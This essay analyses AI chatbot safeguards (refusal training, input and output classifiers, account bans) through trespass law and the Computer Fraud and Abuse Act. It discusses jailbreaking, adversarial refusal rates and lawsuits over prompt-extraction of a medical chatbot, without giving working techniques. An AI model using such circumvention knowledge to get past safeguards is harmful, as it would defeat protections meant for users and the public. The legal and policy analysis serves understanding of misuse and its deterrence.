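# Safeguards that shift responsibility to users instead of preventing misuse

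## Stopping an act and proving it was deliberate

A safeguard is any measure meant to limit harmful use of something. A knee-high fence around a lawn is a simple example. Anyone who wants to walk on the grass can step over it, so it does little to keep people off. But hardly anybody steps over a fence by accident, so an onlooker can conclude that a person standing on the lawn almost certainly saw the limit and chose to ignore it. If there were no fence, that person may have just drifted off the path while reading a phone.

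Safeguards on AI systems, or guardrails, can both prevent a harmful act and help show that it was deliberate. A chatbot that declines a dangerous request may stop somebody from doing harm. If the person gets around the refusal, it has failed as a barrier, but the person can no longer easily claim not to have known about the limit. That evidence is useful because the law often treats deliberate acts differently from accidental ones. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* points out that a company might argue in court that a user who bypassed its safeguards broke the causal link between its model and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass guardrails.

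### The layers around a chatbot

Companies rarely rely on one safeguard. The innermost is refusal training, in which developers use feedback from people or other AI systems to teach the model to decline harmful requests. This training does not prevent all *circumvention*, which means getting a system to do what its safeguards were meant to stop. People call it *jailbreaking* when they do it to a chatbot through prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, calls refusal training the first line of defence and adds that separate filters on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most advanced models.

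An input filter checks the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, define a guardrail similarly, as an algorithm that examines a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether to act on them. The image generator in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* uses both kinds of filter. One classifier can reject a written request before any drawing starts, and another model inspects the finished picture.

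The remaining layers act on the user more than on the text. A warning tells people that they are near or over a limit and leaves them to decide what to do next. Under Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), since replaced, a user who broke the rules might first get a warning to change their behaviour. Terms of use, the contract a provider asks users to accept, usually forbid circumventing safeguards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists attempts to do so among the uses the company may prohibit, alongside weapons development and threats. An account ban cuts off a person who has broken the rules. OpenAI may also close that person's other accounts and try to block new ones, though people can appeal.

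The layers feed into one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes how this works for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the worst requests. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for those two topics and passes anything it flags to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which classifies the threat an answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. An account that sets off enough alarms goes to further automated review and sometimes to a person. The company may then watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, invite the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account.

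OpenAI says it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction" against biological and chemical misuse. It worries less about a single answer getting through because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This is a claim about prevention, and it depends on these measures slowing a determined person over time.

### Two functions and their measures

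A safeguard serves a *preventive function* when it reduces the number or severity of harmful acts. It serves an *evidentiary function* when it provides evidence that a person who got past it knew of the limit and meant to pass it.

The word "evidentiary" has a history in contract law. Lon Fuller argued in 1941 that legal formalities serve several functions. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a contracts casebook, summarises the four he named: a formality supplies evidence that an agreement exists, makes people pause before they commit themselves, deters, and gives them a recognisable form for making a promise binding. A wax seal on a document did at least the first two, because it proved who had made the promise, and applying the hot wax gave that person a moment to reconsider.

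Both functions can be put into numbers. Call a person who intends a harmful use a *misuser* and everyone else an *innocent user*. Someone "gets past" a safeguard by obtaining what it was meant to withhold, so a user who asks for a soup recipe and receives one has not got past anything. Write P(gets past | misuser) for the probability that a misuser gets past. Then:

prevention = 1 − P(gets past | misuser)

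likelihood ratio = P(gets past | misuser) / P(gets past | innocent user)

Prevention is the share of misusers a safeguard stops, from 0 to 1. It ignores severity, so a filter that let every misuser through but made the help they got nearly useless would score 0, which undervalues it. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly getting past the safeguard indicates that a person is a misuser. At a ratio of 1, misusers and innocent users get past equally often, so getting past is no evidence either way. At a ratio of 100, getting past multiplies the odds that the person is a misuser by 100. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, times the ratio.

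### An illustration with 10,000 users

This comparison of two safeguards uses invented figures. A chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 100 are misusers and 9,900 are innocent.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers who get past (of 100) | 95 | 10 |
| Innocent users who get past (of 9,900) | 10 | 99 |
| Prevention | 5% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 940 | 10 |
| Misusers as a share of those who get past | 90% | 9% |

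Safeguard A, the knee-high fence, stops 5 misusers out of 100. The odds that a given user is a misuser are 1 to 99 beforehand and about 9.5 to 1 once the user has got past A. Safeguard B stops 90 misusers out of 100, so a potential victim would clearly prefer it, but roughly ten out of every eleven people who get past B meant no harm. Anyone who had to prove that a particular person intended harm would much rather that the person had got past A.

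The numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1 − prevention, so if the innocent users' rate stays fixed, every improvement in prevention lowers the ratio. If engineers improved Safeguard A so that it stopped 55 misusers and still let through the same 10 innocent users, the ratio would drop from about 940 to about 446. The safeguard would be far better at preventing misuse, but getting past it would be weaker evidence that the act was deliberate.

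The ratio's denominator matters more than one might expect. Suppose that with no safeguard, every misuser would end up with the harmful material, and so would 500 innocent users who asked an awkward question or followed a conversation where it led. The ratio would then be about 20. Safeguard A raises it to 940, which makes having the material much stronger evidence of intent, but almost all of that increase comes from turning back 490 of the innocent users.

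A designer can raise both measures at once with a change that cuts the innocent users' rate by a larger factor than the misusers' rate, and adding layers can do that. If two filters each let through 20% of misusers and 2% of innocent users, either one alone gives 80% prevention and a ratio of 10. If their errors are independent, only 4% of misusers and 0.04% of innocent users get past both, which gives 96% prevention and a ratio of 100. Both gains shrink if the filters tend to let the same people through. OpenAI tries to limit this overlap by training its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, in order to "decorrelate" the two.

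Real tests do not report quite these quantities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The 82.9% is a share of requests, whereas the prevention measure above counts people, who can try again. If every retry were an independent draw at that rate, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer about 85% of the time. This calculation is a reason to treat the figure with care, not a forecast, because real retries are not independent and account review exists partly to catch them. The 95.3% relates to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. It can't serve as the bottom half of a likelihood ratio, because a benign request that gets a benign answer has not bypassed a safeguard. For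 the ratio, a tester would need to know how often innocent users receive material that the system should have withheld.

### Meaning to get past and meaning harm

Many people try to get past safeguards on purpose without sinister motives, although the example so far has assumed that innocent users do so only by accident. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or to get some information. Grosse and Ebert used the term broadly. Because people may jailbreak without knowing the word, they asked respondents whether a chatbot had ever refused them something, and then whether they had tried to get it anyway. The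 results therefore cover self-reported attempts, and don't show how many succeeded or how dangerous the requests were.

Even so, the finding weakens the case for treating circumvention as proof of bad intent. If 990 of the 9,900 innocent users got past Safeguard A, nearly all of them out of curiosity, the likelihood ratio would fall from about 940 to 9.5, and misusers would make up only 9% of those who got past it. Getting past the safeguard would still show that a person ignored the limit, because almost nobody would do so by accident, but it would no longer show that the person meant harm. These two conclusions are easy to confuse because getting past a safeguard seems to support both, and a likelihood ratio is meaningful only once one has said which of them it is evidence for.

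Companies face the same difficulty when they decide whom to ban. OpenAI sends flagged conversations to trained reviewers partly because automated systems can detect a warning sign without fully capturing the user's intent. The reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the person's behaviour over time.

### What "main function" means

Most safeguards both stop misuse and help prove that it was deliberate. A refusal stops some people and warns the rest that their request is prohibited. It may also have the separate effect of deterring people. Account enforcement for GPT-6 Astra clearly combines the two functions. OpenAI may act against an account when it sees signs of malicious intent or repeated attempts to get prohibited help, so a user's attempts to get past one safeguard can become the evidence for cutting off their access.

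Some measures provide evidence but do little to stop misuse. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for developers who build products on the company's Claude models, suggests storing an ID with each request and considering an ID for each user, so that a developer can trace a violation to an individual. An ID doesn't block any requests by itself. But without some such record, nobody could tell who had got past the other safeguards, so the likelihood ratios of those safeguards would have no practical use.

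A safeguard that reveals misuse without preventing it can be a sensible choice. Shippers and customs officers have long put tamper-indicating seals on cargo, which hardly resist anyone but show afterwards that somebody has been inside. An article in American Scientist (2006) defends the practice on the ground that stopping intruders is often impractical and finding out some time later is frequently good enough. Whether it is good enough for a chatbot depends on the harm, since a shipper can replace stolen goods but some of what people might do with a chatbot's help is irreversible.

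A safeguard is *mainly* evidentiary if it stops few misusers but getting past it reveals a good deal about the person who did. This describes the safeguard's effects, not what the company wanted. Engineers might have produced Safeguard A after trying hard to build B and failing, or a legal department might have asked for nothing more, and its numbers would be the same. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski warn in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a company whose safety strategy begins and ends with guardrails may be "managing appearances". All three work for a firm in the AI-risk business, but their warning is fair. Still, test results showing that a guardrail does little don't show that anyone wanted it that way.

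The balance between the two functions also depends on who is trying to get past the safeguard. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% for safe responses on a set of severe biology requests, but it refused only 10.3% of a different set, which attacker programs had written specifically to jailbreak GPT models. OpenAI reports both figures in the same document. They measure the model's trained refusals without the filters used in the product, and the company cautions that the second set does not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same adversarial requests. Still, the older model's refusals were close to Safeguard B against people who simply asked and close to Safeguard A against a skilled attacker. If a working jailbreak spreads from skilled attackers to everyone else, a safeguard that mainly prevented misuse can become one that mainly provides evidence of intent,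 even if its maker changes nothing.

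## Trespass on land: what signs and fences prove

A person who walks across an unfenced field may not know that the owner objects. It could be common land, or a farm whose owner lets the neighbours through. But almost everybody knows not to wander into a stranger's home. American criminal law often draws the same distinction. Entering a building without permission can be an offence even if there is no sign, while for open land many statutes also require *notice*, which means that somebody told the intruder to keep out or made this clear with a sign or a fence.

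The best-known version is in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state criminal law that the institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. By its own count the code influenced thirty-four state enactments. Under section 221.2(2), a "defiant trespasser" is someone who enters or stays in a place, knowing that he has no permission, despite one of these kinds of notice:

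- a direct communication to that person;
- a posted notice, either in a form that the law prescribes or in one that intruders are reasonably likely to see;
- a fence or other enclosure "manifestly designed to exclude intruders".

The fence only has to look as if its builder meant to keep people out. The code sets no minimum height and doesn't require the fence to be hard to climb. A sagging wire fence around a reservoir could count, while a knee-high fence around a lawn might not if it looked like decoration.

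Penalties depend on the kind of notice. Someone who defies a personal order to leave commits a petty misdemeanour, which can bring thirty days in jail. Someone who walks past a sign or climbs a fence commits only a violation, punishable at most by a fine. A likely reason is that people can more plausibly claim to have missed a sign than an order from the owner. The code also provides a defence for anyone who reasonably believed the owner would have let them in, such as a neighbour fetching a ball.

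### Purple paint

Some states let landowners post their land without words. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Criminal trespass* statute repeats the Model Penal Code's forms of notice almost word for word, and since 2019 it has also recognised purple paint on trees or posts. Each mark must be a vertical line at least eight inches long and one inch wide, with its bottom three to five feet from the ground. The marks must be readily visible to anyone approaching and no more than 100 feet apart.

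All of these measurements affect whether people will see the paint. Somebody who crosses a properly marked boundary is never more than 50 feet from a mark near eye level. The paint is useful because it reduces the number of people who cross the line unknowingly, which lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It is worthless as a barrier, since anyone can walk between two trees.

Texas has accepted purple paint since 1997, according to the fact-checking site Snopes. The Texas Legislature's *Burglary and Criminal Trespass* chapter sets the same dimensions but allows gaps of 1,000 feet outside forests. That could leave a walker 500 feet from an inch-wide stripe, although Texas too requires that the marks be readily visible. The chapter also counts a fence obviously meant to hold livestock, or even a visible food crop, as notice that entry is forbidden. A bill introduced for the 2023 session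 would have added that a fence must be in good enough condition for a reasonable person to recognise its purpose. The 2024 text of the code doesn't include that wording, and even under the bill, whether a fence counted as notice would have depended on its appearance, not on how many people it stopped.

The obvious weakness of paint is that a visitor has to know the convention. Pennsylvania's statute gives some protection to a visitor who doesn't, because it still requires that the trespasser knew he had no permission. The Texas statute requires that the person "had notice" and defines notice to include the paint, so on its face, someone who has never heard of the rule has still had notice.

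### What a sign changes for the prosecutor

Suppose a hiker cuts through a disused quarry in Pennsylvania that has no fence, signs or paint marks. A court can't convict the hiker of defiant trespass, even with proof that he knew he had no permission, because nobody gave him notice to keep out.

The owner then paints the posts around the quarry, and the hiker comes back. Now the prosecutor has to prove that the hiker entered, that the marks met the statute's requirements, and that the hiker knew he had no permission. The paint settles the question of notice. It also helps to prove knowledge, since a jury may infer that a person who walked past a row of purple stripes understood them. But the jury doesn't have to infer this, and the hiker might say that he came after dark or mistook the stripes for a surveyor's marks. If the owner finds him and orders him out, and he stays, that answer is no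 longer much use, and the charge rises from a summary offence, the lowest grade, to a misdemeanour.

In other states, a sign further reduces what the prosecutor must prove. Under Ohio's trespass statute (Ohio General Assembly, 2009), if the owner has given no notice against entry, a person commits an offence only by entering "knowingly". Once the owner has put up a sign or a fence, entering "recklessly" is enough, so the prosecutor needs to show only that the intruder disregarded a serious risk that entry was forbidden.

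Massachusetts goes further, since its model jury instruction, *Trespass* (2017), does not require the prosecution to prove that the defendant saw the sign. The prosecution must prove that the sign was reasonably distinct and stood where a reasonably careful trespasser would have seen it. Secure fences with locked gates can replace the sign. Not requiring proof that the defendant saw the sign makes convictions easier, but it also makes each conviction weaker evidence of defiance, because the defendant may not have seen it.

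Courts have reason to be strict about notice when a place looks open to everyone. In *People v. Outlar* (1998), which FindLaw reproduces, a New York court considered a trespass charge involving an apartment building hallway. Landlords had begun to close off hallways that people were used to treating as public, and the court did not want these to be "a trap for the unwary". It held that the charge itself had to show people in the restricted area had notice.

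### What a landowner owes a trespasser

Civil courts have to decide who pays when an intruder gets hurt. Under the traditional rule, which the Illinois Supreme Court's *Quiroz v. The Chicago Transit Authority* (2022) sets out, the answer depends on whether the injured person had permission to be on the land. A landowner must take reasonable care for the safety of guests but generally owes trespassers only a duty not to injure them wilfully or wantonly, because owners need not anticipate people who have no right to be there. A guest who falls through a rotten stair that the owner should have repaired can usually recover damages, while a burglar usually can't.

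The lower duty applies whether or not there is a sign. Since a trespasser is anyone who enters without permission, a person who strays in by mistake has little more protection than a burglar. But an occupant can use a sign to withdraw permission that a visitor would otherwise have. According to the Massachusetts instruction, people may sometimes enter private property to find out whether the occupant wants to deal with them, as a salesman does when he walks up to a front door. A clear "no callers" sign at the gate would probably end that permission and make the salesman a trespasser.

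Some courts and scholars have tried to replace these categories. In 1968 California's highest court, in *Rowland v. Christian*, adopted a single duty of reasonable care towards everyone who enters. *Trespassers on Land* (Henderson, 2009) found that only a minority of the states that had considered the question extended such a duty to trespassers. The American Law Institute then proposed a similar rule, with an exception for "flagrant" trespassers, in its third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of injury law. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *FAQ*, the drafters argued that landowners already had to take care for their guests, so doing the same for trespassers would add little to their burden.

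A sign would presumably matter more under that proposal, since ignoring one is good evidence that a trespass was flagrant. In *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts' Proposed Treatment of the Liability*, Christie (2011) objects to the flagrancy test because juries would have to make subjective judgements about the injured person's moral blame, and because states would differ on what counts as flagrant. ALEC's *Trespasser Responsibility Act*, a model bill written in response to such reforms, would keep the traditional rule and its limited exceptions.

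### Hazards that a sign doesn't excuse

Even the traditional rule doesn't let an owner injure trespassers on purpose. After repeated break-ins at their empty farmhouse in Iowa, Edward and Bertha Briney boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs. *Landmarks*, an article on the case, records that one was 35 feet from the house. In 1967 they also wired a shotgun to fire when anyone opened the bedroom door. The blast destroyed much of Marvin Katko's leg when he came to look for old bottles and jars. Katko had every reason to know that he was trespassing, yet a jury awarded him $30,000.

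H2O's summary of *Marvin Katko v. Edward Briney*, written for law students, mentions that nothing warned intruders about the shotgun, but a sign describing it would not have justified it. McEowen explains in *Act of self-defense precludes insurance coverage* that, under the rule from the case, people may not defend mere property with force that is likely to kill or gravely injure. The Model Penal Code likewise requires that a protective device create no known substantial risk of death or serious injury, and it treats warning probable intruders as a separate matter.

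Cases are harder to decide when a hazard wasn't meant to hurt anyone. In 1977 Sang Yeul Lee, walking home drunk from a party in Chicago, stepped onto a railway crossing and died when he touched an electrified rail about six and a half feet from the pavement. At least five signs carried warnings such as "Danger", "Keep Out" and "Electric Current", and the Chicago Transit Authority had laid uneven boards to make walking there difficult. The Illinois Supreme Court still found for his widow in *Lee v. Chicago Transit Authority* (1992). None of the signs indicated that the current ran through a rail, and the rail itself had no markings. Lee couldn't read English, but the court didn't base its decision on that. The jury set damages at $3 million and halved them because of his own negligence.

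A sign is evidence of what the owner knew as well as what the intruder knew. The signs in Lee's case showed that he had no business on the tracks, but not that he had accepted the danger of the rail, because they gave him no way to recognise it. The court also counted them against the transit authority, reasoning that a body that puts up warnings can foresee that somebody may get hurt.

The authority also argued that nobody had been hurt on that stretch of line in the fifteen months between laying the boards and Lee's death. This is weak evidence that the boards worked. The authority had acknowledged ten injuries between August 1968 and June 1975, or about one and a half a year. If accidents happened independently at that rate, about one in six fifteen-month periods would pass without an injury by chance.

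An obvious danger leads to a different result. In *Quiroz*, a man entered a subway tunnel and fell beside the track, where a train hit him. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the transit authority had no duty to warn him about moving trains, since any reasonable person would recognise the danger. It did not matter whether this man could recognise it.

Owners who know that people keep coming in despite the signs have further duties. *Lee* lists an exception for frequent trespassers, under which an owner who knows or should know that people constantly cross a limited area must take ordinary care towards them. The court also relied on an Arizona case in which a landowner had strung barbed wire across a dry riverbed to keep trespassers out. Hoofprints and tyre tracks showed that people regularly used the route, but the wire was hard to see and she had put up no warning. She was liable for the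 injuries of a man who rode his horse into it.

The second *Restatement of Torts*, from 1965, extends protection even to openly defiant trespassers. In one example, a train driver blows the whistle at a person on the track, then sees that the person can't hear it or obviously intends to ignore it. The driver must then take reasonable care to stop. Illinois has not adopted the section containing this example, but its courts have held railways liable when the crew saw somebody in the train's path and could have stopped in time.

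### Children

Young children may be unable to read a sign, or may read it without grasping the danger. Courts first made an exception for them through the *attractive nuisance* doctrine, which a Wisconsin ruling on Justia describes as one of the earliest departures from the rule that owners owed trespassers nothing. Section 339 of the second *Restatement* restated and broadened it. A landowner is liable when an artificial condition on the land injures trespassing children if all of the following are true:

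- The owner knows or has reason to know that children are likely to trespass there.
- The owner knows or has reason to know of the condition, and should realise that it poses an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury to children.
- The children, because of their youth, don't discover the condition or don't realise the risk.
- The condition's usefulness and the burden of removing the danger are slight compared with the risk.
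- The owner fails to take reasonable care to remove the danger or otherwise protect the children.

The section doesn't mention signs. A sign could help the owner if it made a child realise the risk, or if a reasonable owner would have done nothing more. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, a warning is sometimes enough.

Six-year-old Mark Crawford drowned in a sewage tank at the trailer park where he lived. A six-foot wooden fence surrounded the tank, and the manager testified that she kept the gates locked. But the park's own workers had stacked concrete blocks against the fence like a staircase, and children often played on them. In *Crawford v. Pacific Western Mobile Estates, Inc.* (1977), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that the park could be liable. It treated the fence as proof that the owners knew about the danger, and noted that moving the blocks would have cost almost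 nothing.

The owners' best argument was that even young children know water is dangerous. Section 339 does not usually cover fire, water or heights, because its drafters assumed that any child old enough to go about alone understands their dangers. But they made an exception for distractions. An owner would not normally be liable if a child drowned in a plain artificial pond, but could be if goldfish had drawn a small child to it. The tank in Mark's case held murky water with a ball floating on top, and makeshift bridges ran across it. The court decided a jury could find that these had distracted him from the danger.

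Massachusetts applies both sets of rules. Its prosecutors can rely on a sign that a reasonably careful trespasser would have seen, while the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 85Q* makes landowners liable to trespassing children on nearly the same conditions as section 339. The same sign could therefore help convict an adult but be a poor defence for the owner if a child got hurt. Notice shifts responsibility only to people who could reasonably understand and act on it, and only for some of the dangers on the land. A company that knows children use its chatbot is somewhat like the trailer park, because getting past a refusal may be good evidence that an adult understood the refusal but poor evidence that a ten-year-old understood it.

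## Hacking and digital-lock law applied to chatbots

Two American statutes could apply when someone gets past the limit marked by a chatbot's refusal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), from 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. Section 1201 of the copyright code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Under both, much depends on what kind of barrier the person got past, and a notice alone rarely counts as one. On land, by contrast, a sign or a stripe of purple paint telling people to keep out can be enough to make a walker who ignores it a criminal trespasser.

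### The words of the hacking law

The CFAA's central provision prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers any computer connected to the internet. A stranger who gets into a company's payroll system has no authorization, while an employee who may open the sales records but breaks into the payroll files has exceeded her authorization. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, treats these as the same wrong, differing only in whether the person already had some right to use the computer.

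Congress never defined "without authorization". It did define exceeding authorized access as using legitimate access to get or change information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter", a definition Kerr calls circular. A violation can bring several years in prison. Companies can also sue under the Act, but only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

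The Supreme Court first examined the CFAA's wording closely in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had searched for a licence plate on his department's computer system in exchange for money, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. His login was valid, but the department allowed officers to use the database only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA.

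The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the meaning of the word "so". The government argued that people are entitled "so" to obtain information only if they have a right to it in the particular circumstances. On that view, breaking a workplace policy or a website's terms about the purpose of a search could be a federal crime. The majority thought "so" referred back only to the method of obtaining the information, through a computer that one may use. A worker who may open Folder Y doesn't violate the Act by opening it for a forbidden reason, but she may violate it by getting into Folder X, which is off limits to her. The majority called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't get into a system or a certain area within it.

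Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared computers to land. Someone allowed to enter a property for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another, and Thomas saw no reason to treat a database differently.

The Court did not settle what a gate is made of. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only technological limits matter, or whether contracts and policies can matter too. The Congressional Research Service describes three ways to read the footnote:

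- A written rule might count if it closes off an area completely instead of restricting the reasons for going there. An employee could then break the law by playing solitaire from a games folder that her employer had declared forbidden, even if the folder had no password.
- Courts might look mainly at the technology but interpret it in light of written rules. A password wouldn't restrict much if its owner handed it out and had a policy of letting people use it.
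- The footnote might leave room for earlier rulings that allowed a company to withdraw a user's permission by letter.

The research service also points out that many other passages in the opinion suggest that a violation requires some kind of hacking. A chatbot user who has only broken the provider's terms therefore has a good, though not certain, defence under *Van Buren*.

### Barriers and speed bumps

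Kerr had proposed a test for gates five years earlier. He argues that people share an understanding of which places they may enter on land, so trespass statutes hardly need to spell it out. People agree much less about computers. Kerr cites a survey by Matthew Kugler in which respondents generally thought that an employee who broke the employer's rules by checking the weather at work was using the computer without authorisation. Yet 60% of respondents wanted no punishment, and another 32% wanted nothing worse than a parking ticket.

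Since shared understandings can't yet decide these cases, Kerr wants judges to choose a sensible rule. He proposes that access to a website is unauthorised only if it bypasses *authentication*, a check that the user has a right to the information. A password gate is the standard example. He calls other restrictions speed bumps, because they make access less convenient but leave the site open to everyone. These include written terms, hard-to-guess web addresses and limits based on cookies.

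Judges have not always agreed with Kerr. The classified-ads site Craigslist sent a company called 3Taps a letter telling it to stay away, and blocked its IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. 3Taps got around the block. Judge Charles Breyer held in 2013 that this was unauthorised access, because the block was "a real barrier, and a clear signal" that 3Taps was no longer welcome. Kerr thinks Breyer was wrong. IP addresses change during normal internet use, and he considers getting around an IP block no more blameworthy than craning your neck to see past somebody.

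Breyer and Kerr disagree about how much it matters that a user knew the owner objected. 3Taps knew that Craigslist wanted it off the site, and Breyer gave that knowledge weight, much as a court in a trespass case would give weight to a "no trespassing" sign. Kerr thinks that someone who publishes to the whole world can't make a particular reader a criminal just by objecting, any more than a newspaper can.

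Kerr finds the CAPTCHA harder to judge. Websites use this puzzle to let people in and keep out automated programs, or bots. It resembles a password gate because visitors have to enter a code, but the site shows the code to everybody. A bot also works for a person who could have solved the puzzle by hand. Kerr admits it's a close case but concludes that a CAPTCHA slows people down without withholding permission.

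Kerr does count it as trespass to use stolen credentials, guess a password, or exploit a security flaw to avoid a login. His model is the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who released a program in 1988 that spread across the early internet by guessing passwords and exploiting bugs. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction, partly because he had not used the flawed software "in any way related to their intended function". Kerr compares this to climbing in through an open window, which is trespass even if the climb is easy, just as guessing a password is trespass even if the password is weak.

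### Prompting past a refusal

Legal scholars disagree about how the law should classify jailbreaking. Kilovaty argues in Lawfare that manipulating an AI system through prompts can be a cybercrime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research, and is more worried about people who get a model to write ready-to-run malicious code. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar found a reasonable case for liability but also room for narrower readings of the law. This uncertainty matters to researchers who test AI systems.

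SQL injection is the most helpful comparison for Kilovaty's side. In this attack, a hacker enters text on a website and a badly configured server runs part of it as a command. Kerr regards this as a break-in, even though the hacker only types into a browser. A jailbreak is also text typed into an ordinary box, and it also makes a system do what its owner tried to prevent. It fits even better with a test Kerr once favoured, which defined unauthorised access as tricking a computer into granting greater privileges than its code was designed to allow. He later gave up this test as too vague.

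This argument is hard to make because a chatbot user has usually logged in with an account the provider gave her, and the provider has invited her to type more or less anything. She isn't "without authorization", so a prosecutor would have to show that she exceeded the access she had. Under *Van Buren*, that means showing that she reached an area of the computer, or information in it, that was off limits to her.

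Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to write malicious code that it had refused to write a minute earlier. It is hard to identify a restricted area that the user entered. An SQL injection can open a private database whose records existed before the attack, but the chatbot composed its answer on the spot, using the same model that answers everyone's questions. Refusal training made that answer less likely without putting it in a separate area behind a gate. A model may also refuse a request and then grant a slightly different version of it, and it would be odd to describe that as a gate that was closed for one message and open for the next.

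A filter looks more like a gate, because it is separate from the model. A court that took the gate metaphor literally might hold that a blocked answer was off limits and that anyone who got it past the filter had exceeded authorised access. Under Kerr's test, the filter would still be a speed bump, because it checks the content of a message rather than the identity of the person, and a filter that applies the same rules to every account doesn't authenticate anyone.

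The argument for liability is stronger when a user extracts private information the company was storing, such as another customer's data. This is close to the forbidden Folder X, and how the user got the information wouldn't matter much. A chatbot's confidential instructions are a less certain example, because the company put them in a system it built to talk to the public.

In a case involving the company Rimini, discussed in JOLT Digest, the court held that taking data by a method that the terms of use prohibit does not violate California's hacking law when "the taking itself generally is permitted". Many jailbreaks produce information that the chatbot would have given in response to a more acceptable request, or that it withheld only because it was overcautious. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, those users would have broken a rule about method but not the hacking law. The reasoning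 would help less with material that the provider withholds from everybody.

Kilovaty's view is plausible for prompts that extract stored secrets. But I expect *Van Buren* to be a serious obstacle to it when a prompt merely gets a logged-in user a forbidden answer, and the narrower readings that Albert and colleagues allow for seem to fit that opinion better.

### Borrowed identities and closed accounts

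Courts came closest to deciding the question in three suits by OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had stolen credentials, posed as a medical provider in Florida, and then used dozens of crafted prompts to learn how the product worked. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) called such prompts a type of cyberattack "uniquely harmful to AI systems". Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case and, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, alleged that OpenEvidence had itself opened accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences.

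No judge ruled on any of this. OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October after another medical-AI company, Doximity, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, OpenEvidence settled with a third competitor, Veracity Health.

The remaining suit, which OpenEvidence filed in June 2025, was against Doximity itself. According to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives and staff of impersonating doctors, using real medical providers' identification numbers, and trying to extract confidential information from the chatbot with prompts. Doximity denied the accusations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secrets claim but kept its CFAA claim, and in January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns let both sides'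 claims proceed. The companies settled in October 2026 while they were still exchanging evidence.

Even a verdict might have revealed little about how the law treats ordinary jailbreaks. Posing as a doctor to get into a service for doctors is close to what Kerr means by bypassing authentication, so a jury could have found against Doximity for how its staff got in, whatever they typed afterwards. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account hasn't gained access in a similar way.

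Account bans also have more legal force than refusals. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company entered Facebook with passwords that users had willingly shared. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company's access became unauthorised once it continued after a letter telling it to stop. Kerr likewise thinks that using a cancelled account is trespass, though he is less sure that this applies to a banned user who opens a new one. The legal effect of warning letters is not entirely settled. Shortly after *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider another decision about whether a letter alone can end a user's authorisation.

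The Ninth Circuit ruled on the CFAA again on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms, and in March a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop. The appeals court lifted the order. It interpreted "access" as "entering a computer system itself", and found that the customer had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. In explaining this conclusion, Cooley stresses that the assistant sent its instructions to the customer's computer and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

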